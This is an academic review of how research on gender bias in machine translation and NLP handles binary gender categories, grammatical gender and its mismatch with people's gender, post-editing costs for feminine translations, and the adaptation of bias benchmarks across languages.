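The definition still involves a guess, though a smaller one. A TED profile records which pronoun a speaker goes by in English, and Gaido and colleagues infer from it which endings the speaker would accept in Italian. That inference is usually safe, but nobody asked the speakers to confirm it. The definition's wording is also hard to use consistently. Later in the paper, Gaido and colleagues describe the ordinary case as one where the voice is typical of the gender the speaker "identifies with".

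This restraint is a good reason to define gender by linguistic form, but not to stop at two forms. "They" is as easy to read off a profile as "she". Gaido and colleagues found speakers described with "they" but left them out of the training data. They explained in a footnote that the human translations in their collection contained no gender-neutral wording for these speakers, that such wording is difficult to use consistently in a language with grammatical gender, and that there were very few cases. These reasons concern data and practicality, whereas a definition based purely on accepted forms would have produced at least three groups.

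MT-GenEval has a similar tension. Currey and colleagues write that the benchmark "does not infer or assign gender in any way", because it uses only English sentences that state the gender. But they also say its main limitation is that it covers only two *human genders*, female and male, and that they hope to add more. If the benchmark measures agreement between words, its limitation is that it covers only two sets of words. If it measures how well systems treat people of different genders, the claim that it doesn't assign gender does little to resolve this tension, since the labels "female" and "male" already describe people.

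Rescigno and colleagues go further than most to avoid guessing gender. Their annotators normally tag a personal name in the English text as ambiguous, because names vary between cultures and may not match a person's pronouns. They make an exception for well-known public figures whose gender they can check. But they would presumably also have to use the tag "ambiguous" for a person described outright as non-binary, although the text would be clear. The tag keeps annotators from guessing when the text leaves gender open, but it would also group those cases with people whose stated gender is neither masculine nor feminine.

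### Data, tools and earlier tests

Many papers give a more practical reason. Bentivogli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that gender need not be binary, but say that speech translation has little data, so they rely on the distinction found "in existing natural data". A test built from real talks can contain only what speakers said and translators wrote. This was a reasonable position in 2020, and Gaido and colleagues' work supports it, since they found almost no suitable translations for the speakers in their data whose pronoun is "they".

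Six years later, Manna and colleagues explain that their study of decoder-only models uses two categories because WinoMT "encodes gender as a binary variable" and its software makes the same assumption. They add that no method for testing non-binary gender bias in translation has yet been broadly adopted. None of these reasons is about Italian itself. The first also needs qualifying, because WinoMT does include sentences with "they", though it accepts no translation of them as correct. Manna and colleagues themselves rewrote the whole set with "they" to measure Prior Bias, so extending the English side was evidently not the obstacle. The difficulty is deciding what a good Italian translation would look like and getting software to recognise it.

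Researchers sometimes limit a test to masculine and feminine because the system they use to build it doesn't produce other forms. García-Sardiña and colleagues mention newer forms such as Spanish *abogade* ("lawyer", neither masculine *abogado* nor feminine *abogada*) and the German spelling *Student:in*. They could not include such forms because they used machine translation to produce their job titles, and translation systems would not generate these forms. They explain that a system given the template "They are" would produce a plural with a stereotyped gender.

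A shortage of data can also sustain itself. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, a survey, notes that some researchers who adapted English tests to other languages removed the entries with gender-neutral pronouns, which leaves less material for the next team working in those languages. Still, *FairTranslate* (2025) provides a dataset for English-French translation that goes beyond two genders, and *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) provides one for gender-neutral translation into several languages. These datasets may not be as reliable as the older ones, but a lack of data is now a weaker reason to limit gender to masculine and feminine than it was in 2020.

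A related reason is that researchers want to compare their results with earlier tests, though they tend to act on this more than they argue for it. Manna and colleagues could compare their three models with older systems only because all of them had translated the same sentences. If each team redefined the categories, nobody could tell whether systems were improving. That justifies keeping the old items and scores, but researchers can still add new items. Manna and colleagues added sentences with "they", and this did not change the existing scores.

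When researchers reuse a dataset, however, they also keep earlier decisions about what it contains. ConGA takes its English sentences from gENder-IT, which Vanmassenhove and Monti derived from MuST-SHE in 2021. A 2026 paper can therefore have a new annotation scheme but still use sentences chosen in 2020 to fit two categories.

Some researchers limit the categories to isolate one effect. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, had native speakers read short translated texts about a single person and count the people in them. If a translation switches from "her day" to "his career", a reader may reasonably count two. EuroLLM had the highest or joint-highest quality scores in all three target languages, but readers counted correctly in only 77% to 81% of its translations, compared with 87% to 89% for Gemma 3. The researchers used only "he"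 and "she" in the 360 English texts "to control for known model weaknesses". With "they" in the texts, it would have been harder to tell what had caused a wrong count. However, this choice also leaves out an obvious error that can turn one person into several, translating singular "they" as a plural. *FairTranslate* reports that systems overuse the plural in this way.

### The harm to women

The last reason is that systems treat women worse, and two categories are enough to show it. In the ConGA annotations, for example, when TowerInstruct gave a gender to someone whose gender was unspecified in the English, it used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times. For mBART the figures were 221 and 29. Rescigno and colleagues regard this imbalance as the bias, though they don't count any individual choice as an error, since each makes an acceptable sentence. Outright errors are also lopsided.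 mBART turned a feminine reference into a masculine one 25 times and made the reverse mistake twice.

The systems tested in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* mostly translated the Basque word for housekeeper into Spanish as a masculine noun, even though women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country. Housekeepers scored 23.4 on the study's scale, where 0 means that masculine forms are as common as men are in the occupation and 1 means that they are twice as common.

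*What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) directly measured how much extra work the default creates for people, which such counts don't show. The researchers had Google Translate translate English sentences from MT-GenEval and MuST-SHE, then asked 88 people to correct the results. The editors had to make each translation fit a woman or a man, as if that person had requested a translation of their own biography. Two different editors corrected each translation, one into the feminine and the other into the masculine, so any difference in effort came from the required gender and not from the sentence. Each editor worked on both feminine and masculine versions, which evened out differences in speed and fatigue. Most editors were professional translators, and one group was made up of Italian high-school students.

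Two of the three sets of sentences came from Wikipedia biographies. One set stated the person's gender ("She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore"), and the other did not indicate it ("Hatoyama worked as assistant professor"). The third set, from MuST-SHE, was in the first person and did not indicate the speaker's gender. Each row of the table covers 250 sentences.

| Editors and material | Editing time, feminine | Editing time, masculine | Sentences edited, feminine | Sentences edited, masculine |
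|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, Italian, gender stated | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
| Professionals, Italian, first person | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 | 58 |
| Professionals, Italian, gender open | 2 h 38 min | 0 h 57 min | 243 | 70 |
| Professionals, Spanish, gender open | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
| Professionals, German, gender open | 2 h 12 min | 0 h 30 min | 228 | 40 |
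| Students, Italian, gender open | 2 h 08 min | 0 h 29 min | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took a little over twice as long. Savoldi and colleagues also measured editing, roughly as changes per 100 words, and found 12.7 for the feminine and 4.0 for the masculine. This is about three times as much, although they report four times in their summary. The students changed little apart from gendered words, so the students' figures come closest to the effect of gender alone.

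The first row and the others measure somewhat different things. When the English has "she" and the Italian has a masculine noun, the system has made an error. When the English leaves the gender open, the text doesn't show which version the user wants, so some users will have to correct the translation whichever gender the system uses. The masculine default leaves more of that work to women. If the system had used each gender equally often, women and men would have shared it.

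Savoldi and colleagues counted an unedited sentence as taking no time, although an editor still has to read it. Editors left far more masculine sentences than feminine ones unedited, so including reading time would narrow the gap between them, both in minutes and as a ratio. The sentences also all contain gendered words, as biographies and CVs tend to, so the difference per sentence would be smaller in other kinds of text. The study tested only Google Translate as it was in 2024 or earlier, and the effect may differ in size for the language models people now use.

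Savoldi and colleagues also calculated what the extra editing would cost. Under one common pricing scheme, translators receive 35% of the full rate for light editing and 40% once the amount of editing passes 10 on the scale above. For an average Italian set of 5,629 words, the masculine version would cost €177.30 and the feminine one €202.63. This 14% difference depends on where the higher rate begins, because the feminine average was 10.9, just above the threshold. Under the other scheme they considered, a fixed price per word, the customer pays the same for both versions and the translator does the extra work unpaid.

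Even within two categories, a gap in an automatic score is a poor guide to how much editing effort a given sentence will require. For each sentence, Savoldi and colleagues compared the difference in editing effort between the feminine and masculine versions with the difference in BLEU. The correlation was −0.19 for the amount of editing and −0.18 for time, where −1 would mean that the scores tracked the effort perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated to it. The study used a single system, so it can't show whether the scores would rank systems correctly.

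Later work has looked for the effects of gendered forms elsewhere. *FairQE* (2026), which cites the study, proposes a way to reduce gender bias in programs that estimate translation quality. García-Sardiña and colleagues examined programs that match a job title with vacancies. They entered the feminine and masculine forms of the same title and compared the two ranked lists of results, *S* and *T*, using

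RBO = (1/*k*) Σ |*S*₍d₎ ∩ *T*₍d₎| / *d*,

where *S*₍d₎ and *T*₍d₎ are the first *d* results in each list and the sum runs from *d* = 1 to the full length *k*. In words, the measure takes the share of results that the lists have in common at each depth and averages it over all depths. Identical lists score 1. The five models scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when the vacancies were in the masculine. In the worst Spanish case for one model, eight of the top 20 results for *abogada* ("lawyer", feminine) contained words such as "assistant", "associate" or "intern", compared with two for *abogado*. A woman who used the feminine title would thus have seen more junior jobs, which is an allocational harm.

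Image generators also respond to grammatical form. *Beyond Content* (2025) found that prompts with masculine forms raised the share of men in the pictures by 51 percentage points on average, compared with English prompts. A masculine noun that a translator meant generically can therefore produce a picture of a man.

These results are a strong reason to keep measuring masculine and feminine forms. They also suggest that the harm depends on the forms used rather than the person's identity, since, as Savoldi and colleagues point out, the extra work falls on anyone who wants feminine wording, including a non-binary person who accepts feminine forms or an organisation that uses feminine nouns for everyone. But the evidence of harm to women doesn't show how much work a translation needs when neither form is acceptable.

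Savoldi and colleagues deliberately left out neutral and non-binary forms, which are not standardised in Italian, Spanish or German and are more familiar to some editors than to others. If they had included these forms, some of the measured effort would have come from editors working out what to write rather than from the system's bias. This is a good reason to leave them out of a first experiment, and they say that measuring the additional effort would have needed more tools and money. It is less persuasive as a general reason for using two categories, because a user who needs such a translation has to work out what to write as well as correct the system's bias.

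Their review of earlier research suggests that users themselves raise the subject of non-binary language. Of 105 papers on gender in machine translation, only 24 involved people in measuring bias, and 18 of those used them only to check the output. Five surveyed people the technology might affect, and all five covered non-binary language as well as masculine and feminine forms.

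## How often do papers use the binary proxy, and do they define gender?

Most of the papers discussed so far give a reason for using two gender categories. In several surveys of the field, 78% to 94% of papers on gender used only two, depending on the sample. In the one survey that counted definitions, about half the papers did not clearly define gender.

### How many papers use two categories

Cao and Daumé took a random sample of about 150 papers that mention the word "gender" from the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of research on language technology. Besides work on bias, the sample includes, for instance, papers on programs that guess an author's gender from their writing and purely linguistic studies of noun classes. For 84 of the papers, Cao and Daumé could judge whether the authors assumed, explicitly or implicitly, that social gender is binary.

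Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, read 176 papers specifically about gender bias. In the summer of 2020 they took 126 of these from the bibliographies of two earlier works. In September 2021 they searched by keyword for papers from 2020 and 2021, found 85 suitable ones and drew 50 of them at random. They labelled a paper binary if it considered only men and women.

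Three later surveys cover papers up to about the end of 2024. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviews 189 papers on bias of any kind from the ACL Anthology and three conferences, 151 of them on gender. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 papers on how translation systems handle people's gender. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee) reviews 106 studies of bias in multilingual and non-English models.

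| Survey | Papers counted | Period | Binary only | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Daumé | Papers that deal with social gender | Not stated | 78 of 84 | 92.8% |
| Devinney and colleagues, 2020 round | Papers on gender bias | To mid-2020 | 118 of 126 | 93.6% |
| Devinney and colleagues, 2021 round | Papers on gender bias | 2020–2021 | 41 of 50 | 82.0% |
| Ghosh and Wilson | Bias papers that deal with gender | 2014 to January 2025 | 138 of 151 | 91.4% |
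| Savoldi and colleagues | Papers on gender in translation | 2016–2024 | 105 of 133 | 78.9% |
| Gamboa, Feng and Lee | All multilingual bias studies | To end of 2024 | 72 of 106 | 67.9% |

The last figure is low partly because its denominator includes all 106 multilingual studies, of which only 92 examine gender bias. If all 72 binary studies are among those 92, as seems likely, the share is 78%. Gamboa, Feng and Lee also found 18 studies that cover non-binary identities (17.0% of the 106) and eight that cover transgender identities (7.5%).

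The 93.6% for the 2020 round slightly understates how uniform the practice was. Seven of the 126 papers contained so little about gender that Devinney and colleagues could not tell what the authors meant by it, and did not label them binary. Of the other 119, all but one were binary, and the exception appears to be Cao and Daumé's own paper. Later work sometimes misquotes the figure. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) applies "over 93%" to all 176 papers, but the share across both rounds is 90%.

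Translation and multilingual research have the lowest shares of papers using two gender categories, although the argument that grammar requires a choice is strongest there. If grammar were the main reason for using two categories, we would expect these fields to have the highest shares. The comparison is rough because Savoldi and colleagues deliberately included papers on gender-inclusive translation, which often go beyond two categories. Still, the general literature on bias is mostly about English, and English grammar can't explain why 91% of the papers on gender in Ghosh and Wilson's sample treat it as binary.

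### Whether researchers say what gender is

These surveys classify a paper as binary whether it checks the gender of Italian participles or sorts authors into women and men by their profile photos. Readers need to know what the researchers took gender to be to distinguish the two kinds of paper.

The distinction between linguistic and social gender matters most for interpreting bias tests, but it has the weakest statistics. Cao and Daumé found that three of the 27 papers that dealt with both kinds of gender (11.1%) distinguished them. Among the papers on coreference resolution, one of 18 did. If one more of the 27 papers had made the distinction, the share would have risen to 15%. Devinney and colleagues likewise write that the papers they read "consistently" conflate social and linguistic gender, but they did not count how many do.

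The evidence on definitions is better. Sixty-two papers from the 2020 round (49.2%) and 24 from the 2021 round (48%) never explain what gender is, although readers can roughly infer it from the methods. In another seven papers from 2020 and two from 2021, readers can't infer it at all. The rest, a little under half, discuss gender to some extent, though Devinney and colleagues found many of these discussions shallow and without citations. The share of papers without a clear definition hardly changed between the two rounds, even though the share of binary papers fell.

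Savoldi and colleagues report, without giving an exact number, that most of the 105 binary papers on translation also do not discuss which concept of gender they use. They add that researchers often present results for "male" and "female", or for men and women, where "masculine" and "feminine" would be more accurate.

Many researchers don't define bias either. Ghosh and Wilson found that 155 of the 189 papers they reviewed (82%) give no definition beyond examples or a mathematical metric. Of the 133 papers on translation, 108 explicitly refer to gender bias, and 50 of those treat it as a purely technical or linguistic problem, without discussing whom it might harm.

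### What researchers use as a proxy

Devinney and colleagues also recorded what each paper treated as evidence of gender. Some papers used several proxies, so the columns add up to more than the number of papers.

| Proxy | 2020 round (126 papers) | 2021 round (50 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 34 | 18 |
| Lists of gendered words | 31 | 15 |
| Word pairs, such as "king" and "queen" | 26 | 9 |
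| First names | 21 | 8 |
| Annotated gender labels | 12 | 6 |
| Grammatical gender | 6 | 4 |
| Author's gender (inferred by annotators in the 2020 round, self-reported in the 2021 round) | 5 | 1 |
| Profile photos labelled by people | 3 | 1 |
| Profile photos labelled by software | 3 | 0 |
| Sentence pairs | 2 | 0 |
| None, or not specified | 11 | 2 |

Only six papers in the 2020 round and four in the 2021 round used grammatical gender. This is mainly because 82.5% of the papers in the 2020 round dealt only with English, but there must be other reasons, since 42% of the papers in the 2021 round covered other languages and still only 8% used grammatical gender. The papers that used it generally studied how grammatical and social gender correspond, for example in correct translations, or developed ways to measure bias in languages that have grammatical gender. They generally did not treat it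 as a proxy for people's social gender.

Few of these researchers could therefore have justified using two categories by pointing to grammar, because English grammar doesn't require leaving "they" out of a count of pronouns. Cao and Daumé found that only two of the 56 English papers to which the question applied considered singular "they" or neopronouns.

A proxy can also introduce a definition of gender that the researchers never state. Several papers in the survey by Devinney and colleagues reuse a list of words "associated with gender by definition" that includes *uterus*, *penis* and *testosterone*. A study that uses this list treats gender as partly physical. If it also uses "he" and "she", it combines lexical gender, referential gender and anatomy in one score.

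### Acknowledging other genders without changing the method

About a fifth of the papers in the 2020 round, and about a third in the 2021 round, acknowledged that gender is not binary but used a binary method anyway. Most of the acknowledgements were a sentence or two in a footnote or limitations section. Some seem inconsistent with the rest of the paper. For example, Devinney and colleagues cite a literature review by Sun and colleagues that recommends considering non-binary genders in future work but defines gender bias as a preference for "one gender over the other".

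Such statements are much more common in Ghosh and Wilson's sample, where 114 of the 138 binary papers (83%) mention the binary focus as a limitation. Even out of all 151 papers on gender, the share is 75%, more than twice that in the 2021 round. Researchers have probably become more likely to mention the problem, but the sample goes back to 2014, so it should also include many papers from the years when acknowledgements were rarer. Ghosh and Wilson may just have counted briefer remarks as acknowledgements.

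Papers that explain their use of the binary proxy usually say that existing datasets have only two labels. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of German, attributes its binary framework to "current methodological constraints", but its ethics statement doesn't say what these are. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) is more specific. It examines how often a model's stories about people in 15 occupations present them as women, and compares the results with US labour statistics for 2025, which have only two categories. This is a good reason to leave non-binary people out of the comparison, but researchers could still report how often the stories use "they" or leave gender open, since that needs no official statistics.

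Some researchers tried to change the method but ran into difficulties. Devinney and colleagues mention two studies, by Yeo and Chen and by Vig and colleagues, that included singular "they". Neither team could analyse its results for "they" in the same way as those for "he" and "she", partly because models tended to process "they" as a plural. In the 2021 round, nine papers considered more than two genders at least in theory, but more than half had trouble doing so in practice, for instance because their data included few non-binary people.

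### Is the practice changing?

Putting the surveys in order of publication doesn't reveal a meaningful trend. The binary share would rise from 79% in May 2025 to 91% in August 2025, but only because one survey covers papers on translation and the other covers papers on bias in general. The surveys also use different criteria. Cao and Daumé looked for assumptions about social gender, whereas Gamboa, Feng and Lee looked at which identities the proxies in a test represent. Because all the surveys draw heavily on the ACL Anthology, the same paper can appear in several of them. Ghosh and Wilson's single figure covers more than ten years, so a recent change in researchers' methods would barely affect it. The largest survey, Stańczak and Augenstein's review of 304 papers, gives no percentage.

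Comparisons within a survey are more informative. The fall from 93.6% to 82% in the survey by Devinney and colleagues suggests some change, but they chose the papers differently in each round, and the 82% is uncertain by about seven points either way because it comes from a sample of 50 out of 85 papers. Savoldi and colleagues used the same search for every year and also found an increase in work that goes beyond two categories. Such work was usually a minor part of a paper at first, but later it was increasingly the main subject. This is probably the best evidence that translation research is changing, although we can infer little from it about other kinds of bias research.

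None of these surveys shows what share of papers from 2025 and 2026 treats gender as binary. *Queer NLP* (2026), by Weber, Wang and colleagues, comes closest in time. It covers 86 papers from the ACL Anthology, including 19 from the field's main conference in 2025. But they selected papers because they deal with queer people, so the survey can show what such research covers but not how common it is. About 77% of the papers cover English. In an earlier draft, Weber and colleagues counted 25 papers on how systems handle gender-neutral pronouns, neopronouns or unusual combinations such as "her wife". Pronouns are therefore a common proxy in this research too.

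In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) checked the public documentation of 15 leading chat models of the time. Developers reported results on a benchmark that compares social groups for only five of them. All five were tested on BBQ, which includes some items about transgender men and women, but two of the other benchmarks, Winogender and WinoBias, cover only women and men. All these models are now several generations old.

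The more recent count, *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026), examined six English speech datasets that researchers use, or could use, to compare how well systems work for different groups of speakers. In each dataset, between 0% and 1.4% of the speakers were identifiably queer, which in practice meant transgender or non-binary, because the datasets record gender but not sexual orientation. Common Voice, the largest, has 94,911 speakers and offers "non-binary" and "transgender" as labels, but no speaker had chosen either. Some non-binary people took part in Fairspeech, a smaller dataset, but its creators left out their recordings because there were too few for reliable results. Researchers who use Fairspeech can therefore truthfully say that their data contain only two genders.

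## Where does grammatical gender part from the gender of the person meant?

The Italian word for "victim", *la vittima*, is feminine whatever the victim's gender. An Italian newspaper reporting a man's death writes *la vittima è stata trovata* ("the victim was found"), with a feminine article and participles, and readers don't take him for a woman. A test that infers people's gender from such forms will therefore make mistakes even when everyone mentioned is a woman or a man.

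### Nouns with a fixed gender

*La guardia*, "the guard", is also feminine whatever the person's gender. If an English sentence refers to a guard as "he" and a system writes *la guardia*, the translation is correct, but a scorer like WinoMT's, which compares the noun's gender with the pronoun's, would count it as an error. If the English had "she", the scorer would count the same translation as correct, even if the system had not used the pronoun. Minimal Pair Accuracy, which requires the noun's gender to change with the pronoun, would always be zero for this word. A system could score higher only by avoiding *guardia*, for instance by writing *il guardiano*, which usually means a caretaker or keeper.

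German *das Mädchen*, "the girl", is neuter because every noun with the diminutive ending *-chen* is neuter. The word refers to a female person, but a scorer that accepts only feminine nouns for women and girls would reject it. *Das Opfer*, "the victim", is also neuter, so news reports about the same male victim may use a feminine noun for him in Italian and a neuter one in German.

If the English sentence calls a nurse "she", a WinoMT-style scorer would count the usual Icelandic word, the masculine *hjúkrunarfræðingur*, as an error. It would accept *hjúkrunarkona*, literally "nursing woman", so a system could gain points by using the less usual word. According to *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, one team removed words whose grammatical gender can differ from the person's gender and looked for substitutes, while others kept them and warned that they might affect the results.

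In Greek, the noun alone may not show the gender of the person meant. The traditional word for a member of parliament, *vouleftís*, has the same form for men and women, and only the article or a pronoun shows which is meant. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) note in *Assumed Identities* that Greek speakers increasingly also use a feminine form, *vouléftria*. A scorer that used only the noun's ending would classify a woman called *vouleftís* as a man.

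A scorer that checks only gender can also accept a wrong translation. In their paper on Minimal Pair Accuracy, Manna and colleagues show that ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" as *la governante* (a female housekeeper) in March 2025, although the English sentence had "he". Changing the article to *il* would make the gender right but the meaning wrong, because *il governante* means "the ruler".

Rescigno and colleagues write that the grammatical gender of a word for a living being usually matches the being's own gender. That is true of most Italian job titles, so exceptions like *guardia* probably have little effect on a system's overall score. They matter more when researchers report results for individual occupations.

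### Masculine forms for people of any gender

The generic masculine, a masculine form used for people of mixed or unknown gender, is far more common than these nouns. In French and Portuguese, the masculine plural is the default even for a group of many women and one man (*Data From the NeFeLaE Project*). *Les médecins sont arrivés*, "the doctors have arrived", may describe a group of men or a mixed group. Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet (2023), in *Neutral is not fair enough*, use both senses in one sentence: *J'ai trente-quatre étudiants en cours, dont seulement sept sont des étudiants*. The speaker has 34 students, of whom only seven are men.

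A scorer can correctly label the word *étudiants* masculine, but this doesn't show that the translation presents the students as men, because French also uses the masculine plural for mixed groups. The same problem affects singular nouns when the English doesn't indicate gender. Traditional Italian grammar allows *il dottore* for a doctor of unknown gender, so Prior Bias, the share of masculine nouns in sentences with "they", reflects both this convention and any stereotype about doctors.

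Rescigno and colleagues tag every generic masculine as masculine because they don't regard it as neutral. In one of their English sentences, some people of unspecified gender were "completely convinced" of a young man's guilt. TowerInstruct translates this with the masculine plural *convinti*, as a traditional grammar would require. The researchers count such translations as part of a masculine imbalance, which they classify as bias rather than error.

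Another example from Rescigno and colleagues is wrong under any convention. The English describes women who had to stop working once they married because their husbands wouldn't let them. Both tested systems correctly used the feminine *sposate* for "married", but later in the same sentence wrote *li*, the masculine "them". The group consists only of women, so Italian requires *le*. Because Rescigno and colleagues separate bias from error, they can distinguish this mistake from the conventional *convinti*.

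### How readers understand the generic masculine

A masculine plural can include women, but readers may not think of women when they see it. Spinelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Gygax and Gabriel in which French speakers saw a word for a relative, such as "brother" or "sister", and had to decide quickly whether that person could belong to a group named in the masculine plural, such as *musiciens* ("musicians"). They accepted male relatives more readily. *Gauging the Impact of Gender Grammaticization in Different Languages* describes the same kind of task with pairs such as *tante* ("aunt") and *infirmiers* ("nurses"), where people said yes more often and faster when the relative was a man.

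Other experiments compared the generic masculine with alternatives. When Brauer and Landry asked French speakers to suggest candidates for prime minister, people named nearly three times as many women if the question used *candidat/candidate* instead of *candidat* alone. Tibblin and colleagues had people estimate the share of women in groups whose names carry no strong stereotype. The estimates were consistently below 50% with the generic masculine, and between 49.1% and 50.0% with four gender-fair alternatives.

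Spinelli and colleagues tested whether removing gender marking is enough to prevent a masculine bias. They asked 74 students to rate 46 French nouns that have the same form for women and men, and chose 22 that the students associated about equally with both. Another 47 students, 44 of them women, then read sentences such as *L'élève commençait à réviser* ("The student began to study"), where neither the noun nor the article shows gender. Three seconds later they saw a second sentence beginning with *il* ("he") or *elle* ("she"), and judged as fast as possible whether it sensibly continued the first. Their responses still showed a masculine bias. In a second experiment, written double forms such as *un·e enfant* ("a child") reduced the bias more than unmarked forms did.

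The evidence for a male bias is strongest for nouns. *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* (2021) reports that researchers have found it consistently for nouns in German, French and Norwegian, using methods such as eye-tracking and recordings of brain activity. *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men*, a study of Polish, reaches a similar conclusion about nouns and third-person pronouns but also lists two studies that found no effect.

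Grammar can't be the whole cause of the bias toward men. Renstrom, Lindqvist and colleagues (2023) found that people also think of men more than of women when they read the gender-neutral pronouns of Finnish and Turkish. French readers may therefore already have part of the bias before they read a masculine form.

In bias tests, a count of generic masculines is poor evidence of a translation's literal meaning, but reasonable evidence of whom its readers are likely to imagine. A system that writes *étudiants* for a mixed class is using correct French, but it probably still makes the women in the class less visible.

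### The gender of things in word vectors

Grammatical gender also affects bias measures that involve no translation. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, which a program learns from the words that appear near it. Words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. To measure gender bias, researchers often take the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man", **d** = **f** − **m**, and calculate how closely another word's vector **w** points in that direction:

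bias(*w*) = cos(**w**, **d**)

In English, a positive value for "nurse" indicates that people write about nurses much as they write about women. In Italian, *la* and *bella* ("beautiful") often appear near *donna* ("woman"), but they also often appear near *luna* ("moon"), because both nouns are feminine. The vector for *luna* therefore moves towards the vector for *donna*, and the formula gives *luna* a female bias. The formula does the same to *guardia* and to the feminine form of any job title, whatever people think of the job.

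Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg demonstrated this in *How Does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (2019). In Italian and German, nouns for things had more similar vectors when they shared a gender. Their remedy was to remove gender marking from the neighbouring words before training. In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019), Zhou, Shi and colleagues corrected the measure instead, for Spanish and French. They found the direction **g**, of length 1, that best separates masculine from feminine nouns for things, and subtracted it from the direction for women and men:

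**d′** = **d** − (**d** · **g**)**g**

The remainder, **d′**, should reflect meaning more than agreement. The correction assumes that grammar affects nouns for people in the same way as nouns for things. This is plausible but hard to check, because the grammatical gender of words like *donna* nearly always matches the gender of the person meant.

Word vectors of this kind are an old technology, but researchers still use the measures built for them. Of the 106 studies in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, 32 calculate bias from a model's internal vectors, and about three quarters of those 32 date from 2020 or later. The survey also cites evidence that such measures correlate only weakly with how a system behaves in use. Rescigno and colleagues argue that nouns for things can't be used to evaluate social bias, because their gender is purely grammatical.

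### Grammatical gender in generated text and pictures

Newer models also respond to the gender of nouns. *Beyond Content* cites work by Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024), in which language models tended to describe a bridge as "beautiful" in German, where the noun is feminine, and as "strong" in Spanish, where it is masculine.

*Beyond Content* examined generated images of people. In each of five languages, the researchers collected 40 nouns whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype of the person described, such as French *une sentinelle* and German *die Wache*, both feminine words for a guard. They used dictionaries to exclude nouns that have a counterpart in the other gender. They put the nouns into four prompts, such as a request for the face of a single person at work, and in April 2025 generated 28,800 images with DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux Pro 1.1. Vision-language models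 labelled the people male, female or neither, and the percentages exclude those labelled "neither".

The study found that masculine nouns raised the share of men by 51 points, while feminine nouns had a much smaller and less regular effect. With feminine nouns, the share of women averaged 38%, three points higher than with the English equivalents and 18 points higher than with Chinese prompts. (The paper's abstract gives 28% for English, but its detailed results average about 35%.) Individual systems differed widely. French feminine nouns raised the share of women from 15% to 53% in Flux, but German ones lowered it from 53% to 25% in DALL-E 3.

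The researchers suspect that developers have already worked to reduce bias in English prompts, so that pictures of guards and bosses made from English prompts already include more women, but they say their data can't prove this. Some of the large masculine effect may also come from the choice of words. English "gossip" can mean a person, stereotypically a woman, but the French and German equivalents in the study, *commérage* and *Tratsch*, mean the talk itself. "Tomboy" means a girl, so English prompts should produce girls whatever the grammatical gender of the German *Wildfang*. The effect remained when the researchers compared only occupations, and in one comparison it grew to 94 points in Spanish, so grammar is very likely the main cause, though it is harder to say how much of the 51 points it explains.

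A writer who asks in French for a picture of *une sentinelle* (a guard) has not specified the guard's gender. Image systems, like WinoMT's scorer, can treat the noun's arbitrary grammatical gender as information about the person.

### Why English tests do not carry over

Many English bias tests consist of sentence pairs that differ only in gender, such as "He was timid" and "She was timid". Researchers compare the probabilities a language model assigns to the two sentences. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* describes a problem Steinborn and colleagues (2022) had when they adapted such pairs to Finnish. Both sentences become *Hän oli arka*, because *hän* means both "he" and "she". Identical sentences always have the same probability, so a model would appear perfectly unbiased on any such pair left in a test.

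Steinborn and colleagues replaced the pronouns with gendered names, and another team used words such as "man" and "woman". These replacements make a comparison possible again, but a name also suggests age, class and nationality, so a difference in results between two names isn't necessarily due to gender.

French causes the opposite problem. The English sentences "Women talk a lot" and "Men talk a lot" differ in one of their four words. A natural French translation, *Les femmes sont bavardes* and *Les hommes sont bavards*, differs in two of four because the adjective agrees with the noun.

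This matters because of how the best-known test of this kind, CrowS-Pairs, calculates its score. For each sentence *S*, it adds up the log-probabilities of the words that both sentences share, each predicted from the rest of the sentence:

score(*S*) = Σ log P(*u* | the other words of *S*)

In English, the shared words are "talk a lot", so the score reflects how well the stereotype fits "women" compared with "men". In French, the word that expresses the stereotype is *bavardes* in one sentence and *bavards* in the other, so the sum leaves it out because it is not shared. Only *les* and *sont* ("the" and "are") remain, and their probabilities show very little about whether the model associates women with being talkative.

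Névéol and colleagues (2022) solved this by rewording the pair as *Les femmes parlent à tort et à travers* and *Les hommes parlent à tort et à travers*. Only one of the eight words now differs, and both sentences again express the stereotype in the same words. But avoiding agreement slightly changed the stereotype being tested, because the French phrase means to talk without thinking, which is a harsher judgement than talking a lot.

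Such changes make it risky to compare bias scores across languages. If a model's bias score is lower in French than in English, the model may be less biased in French, or the French items may describe different stereotypes. Readers need to know how researchers adapted each item, but only 45 of the 124 benchmarks in the survey explicitly document the cultural and linguistic decisions behind them.

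### Tests that start from languages without gender

When researchers translated WinoMT into Basque, its "he" and "she" versions became identical, as in Finnish. Removing duplicates left 1,827 sentences, less than half of the original set. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* makes use of the lost gender distinction. Since the Basque doesn't show whether a cook or a nurse is a woman, any gender in the Spanish or French translation comes from the system.

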